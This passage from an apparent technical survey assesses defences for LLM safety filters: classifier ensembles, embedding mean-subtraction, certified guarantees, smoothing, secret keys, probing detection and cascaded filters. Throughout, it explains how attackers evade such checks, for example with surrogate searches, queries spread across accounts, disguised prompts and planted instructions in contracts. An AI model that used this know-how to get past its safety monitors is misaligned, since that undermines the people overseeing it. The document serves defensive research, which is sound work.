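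They then built an ensemble of 100 SVMs, each with its own random subset of the features, and tested it on files that Šrndić and Laskov's gradient attack had produced to fool a single SVM. The size of the feature subset was critical. Training the SVMs on different files instead of different features did not help. In the middle column, the first number is for attackers without the real training data and the second is for attackers with it.

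| Features given to each SVM | Disguised files flagged or left uncertain, out of 100 | Harmless files recognised, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 and 99 | 2 |
| 7.5% | 100 and 100 | 41 |
| 10% | 99 and 92 | 93 |
| 12.5% | 5 and 1 | 94 |

A developer who chose 12.5% would have had an accurate detector that gave almost no protection, and could have discovered this weakness only by testing the attack. Smutz and Stavrou write that their approach foils the gradient attack, but nobody had targeted the ensemble with it.

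For text, a developer could take votes from classifiers built on several embedding models. Classifiers built on random subsets of one embedding's dimensions would probably disagree less usefully, because a small part of an embedding often classifies texts almost as well as the whole. Different models differ more in which texts they place close together, so comparing them could expose a text disguised for one of them. Each extra model adds running time, and innocent but unusual prompts would also cause disagreement.

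### Subtracting the mean embedding

Liang and colleagues, who used the direction that all embeddings share to evade classifiers, propose removing it as their main defence. The developer estimates the mean embedding $\bar e$ from a large sample of texts, subtracts it from every embedding and scales the result back to length one:

$$\tilde e(s) = \frac{e(s) - \bar e}{\|e(s) - \bar e\|}.$$

Suppose the mean embedding is $(0.8, 0, 0)$ and two unrelated texts have the embeddings $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.64. Subtracting the mean and scaling to unit length gives $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.

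Liang and colleagues tested this correction on sentence-t5-base with three types of classifier, for both prompts and completions. They report that it undid much or all of the attack's damage to the AUC, depending on the classifier, and also raised the AUC on ordinary texts. The correction takes one subtraction and one rescaling per text and doesn't require retraining the embedding model, but the developer has to convert the stored examples, refit any classifier and choose a new threshold.

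Also dividing each number by its standard deviation, a common step called standardisation, gave little protection and sometimes made things worse. Ordinary texts vary very little along the shared direction, so standardisation magnifies the change the attack makes there. If their standard deviation is 0.02 along that direction and 0.3 elsewhere, a shift of 0.1 becomes five standard deviations along the shared direction but only a third of one elsewhere.

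Subtracting the mean can't by itself improve logistic regression, because the classifier already adds a constant to its score, and refitting that constant has the same effect. Any gain there has to come from the rescaling. Subtraction does help a blocklist that compares raw cosines, because it spreads unrelated texts apart and makes one threshold mean roughly the same thing in different models.

Liang and colleagues write that the correction can "eradicate the risk" from the attack texts they found, but they found those texts before adding the defence and tested it on only one embedding model. An attacker could run a new search against the corrected embeddings. The shared direction would no longer help, but there would still be other directions in which the embedding fails to track meaning. The correction still seems worth making because its drawbacks are small.

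They also recommend removing rare and garbled tokens from the model's vocabulary, or resetting their vectors and training the model a little further. Removing tokens could hurt accuracy in languages that the training data barely covers.

### Guarantees and random copies

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a detector's verdict. For a blocklist, one follows directly from the triangle inequality. If a text lies at angle $\beta$ from a stored example and the threshold angle is $\theta$, the filter flags every text whose embedding lies within $\theta - \beta$ of it. With a threshold of 31.8 degrees and a text 10 degrees from the example, the guarantee covers 21.8 degrees. For a filter that takes the label of the nearest example, a harmful verdict is safe against any move shorter than

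$$\frac{d_S - d_H}{2},$$

where $d_H$ is the distance to the nearest harmful example and $d_S$ the distance to the nearest harmless one.

These guarantees hold only if the embedding moves less than a set distance, but an attacker changes the words. To protect against rewording, the developer would also need a limit on how far any permitted rewording can move the embedding, and ordinary training doesn't provide one. Adversarial training made image encoders less sensitive to changes in their input, though these encoders often did worse on ordinary images.

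Smoothing gives a guarantee about the words themselves. The filter makes many copies of a prompt, deletes random words from each and takes a majority vote. Suppose a prompt has 50 words, each copy keeps five of them, and an attacker has replaced five words. The share of copies that contain none of the replaced words is

$$\binom{45}{5} \Big/ \binom{50}{5} \approx 0.58.$$

The attacker can therefore change at most 42% of the votes. If the filter would flag more than 92% of the copies of the original prompt, it is certain to flag the altered prompt.

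However, few requests are recognisable from five random words. If each copy keeps 25 words, almost 98% of copies contain at least one replaced word and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who rewrites or translates the whole prompt. Smoothing is slow, too. Liang and colleagues describe checking several altered versions of a prompt as resource-intensive, and at Reflex-Guard's 35 ms per embedding, processing 20 copies one after another would take 0.7 seconds.

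### Secret keys and repeated queries

Some intrusion detectors kept part of their calculation secret to prevent evasion. KIDS, a network detector from 2010, used a secret key to build its model of normal traffic and compute its scores. Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, recovered the key with a small number of queries, provided the detector gave feedback on them. Anagram, another network detector, used a secret random mask to process each packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports that a short period of probing reveals the mask, and that an attacker who knows it can evade Anagram more easily than if Anagram used no mask. The paper offers a simple countermeasure to this attack, but the result is a reason to test what happens when an attacker learns the secret before adding one to a detector.

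Using a secret rotation of all the vectors as a key would not protect an embedding filter. Rotating two vectors together leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, so the filter would accept exactly the same texts. Switching secretly between embedding models would change the verdicts, but an attacker could look for a text that passes under several of the models.

Limiting feedback makes a secret last longer. Smutz and Stavrou, like Xu's group, suggest hiding exact scores. A developer can also look for probing. Someone who adjusts one request many times sends many texts with similar embeddings, so a filter could store each account's recent embeddings and raise an alarm when too many are close together. But people also rephrase harmless questions after a refusal, so the limit can't be very strict, and storing their recent embeddings reduces their privacy. An attacker can also spread the queries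 over many accounts.

None of this helps against a search on a surrogate. Šrndić and Laskov point out that a target may notice probing, which makes an offline attack preferable. In all four scenarios, they sent PDFrate only the finished files, so an alarm for repeated queries would have been unlikely to stop them.

### A cheap filter before an expensive one

Developers often combine a fast filter with a slower, more accurate one. The benefit depends on when the second filter runs. Suppose the first filter misses 12% of harmful prompts and flags 3% of harmless ones, roughly the rates of Galinkin and Sablotny's nearest-neighbour filter, and the second misses 5% and flags 1%. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows:

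| Arrangement | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags the prompt | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Block only if both do | 16.4% | 0.03% |

In the second arrangement, the second filter, which takes more compute, only has to check the prompts the first one flags. That is about 31,000 out of a million prompts, if 1,000 of the million are harmful. The first arrangement saves almost no compute, because nearly all traffic passes the first filter and still needs the second check. If the two filters' mistakes are not independent, it could also miss as much as 5% of harmful prompts, which happens when the first filter misses everything the second one misses.

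*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a two-stage filter on legal contracts that contained instructions aimed at an AI reviewer. A cheap language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked every document and passed those it flagged to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Together they caught 90.0% of the attacks with no false positives. Haiku alone, flagging only documents about which it was 95% confident, caught 84.4% with 0.53% false positives. On a harmless control set, the second model reduced the false positive rate from 65% to zero and added only about 0.02 cents per document to the cost.

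The two models sometimes failed on different documents. The cheaper model caught more cases of one kind of attack than the frontier model, which applied too strict a standard. If both models must flag a document to raise an alarm, the second can cancel a correct flag from the first, which loses some of the benefit of having two different checks.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes a similar gate. A lightweight detector looks for sudden changes in how unpredictable a prompt's words are, and Llama Guard checks only the prompts it flags. The researchers had optimised some of the test prompts against Llama Guard, and these lowered its detection rate. The gate can't fix this, because the system blocks a prompt only if Llama Guard also flags it.

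GuardChain, the system in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), checks prompts first against a list of text patterns, then with a small classifier on a CPU, and finally with a larger model on a GPU. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on. The small classifier passes on only prompts whose score lies within 0.15 of its decision boundary. The paper found that narrowing this band saves calls to the large model but misses more harmful prompts.

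The band works better for ordinary uncertainty than for mimicry, because a well-disguised prompt can score as clearly harmless and never reach the last stage. *Reflex-Guard* reports that different families of disguised prompts produce different patterns of scores and proposes adapting the threshold accordingly. With its default threshold of 0.25, a band of 0.15 would send only prompts that score at least 0.10 to the last stage, which might still exclude some of the 60 disguised prompts that Reflex-Guard missed.

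An embedding blocklist is risky as a gate in front of a second filter for the same reason. On Aegis 2.0, the blocklist in the codebook study missed half of the harmful prompts even at its more balanced threshold, without any attempt to disguise them, so the second filter would never have received them. The developer would save most of the computation but lose half the protection.

A safer use of the blocklist is to block close matches immediately and send everything else to the trained classifier. This saves little computation, but the blocklist can still be updated quickly.

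Checks also differ more when they examine different texts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences by stage, from safety training through checks on the prompt to checks on the prompt and reply together. When Xin and colleagues used LlamaGuard to check both prompts and completions, the misses overlapped only modestly, but the attacker had not adapted to either check. False positives also accumulate across checks, as they did in the stacks that *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested.
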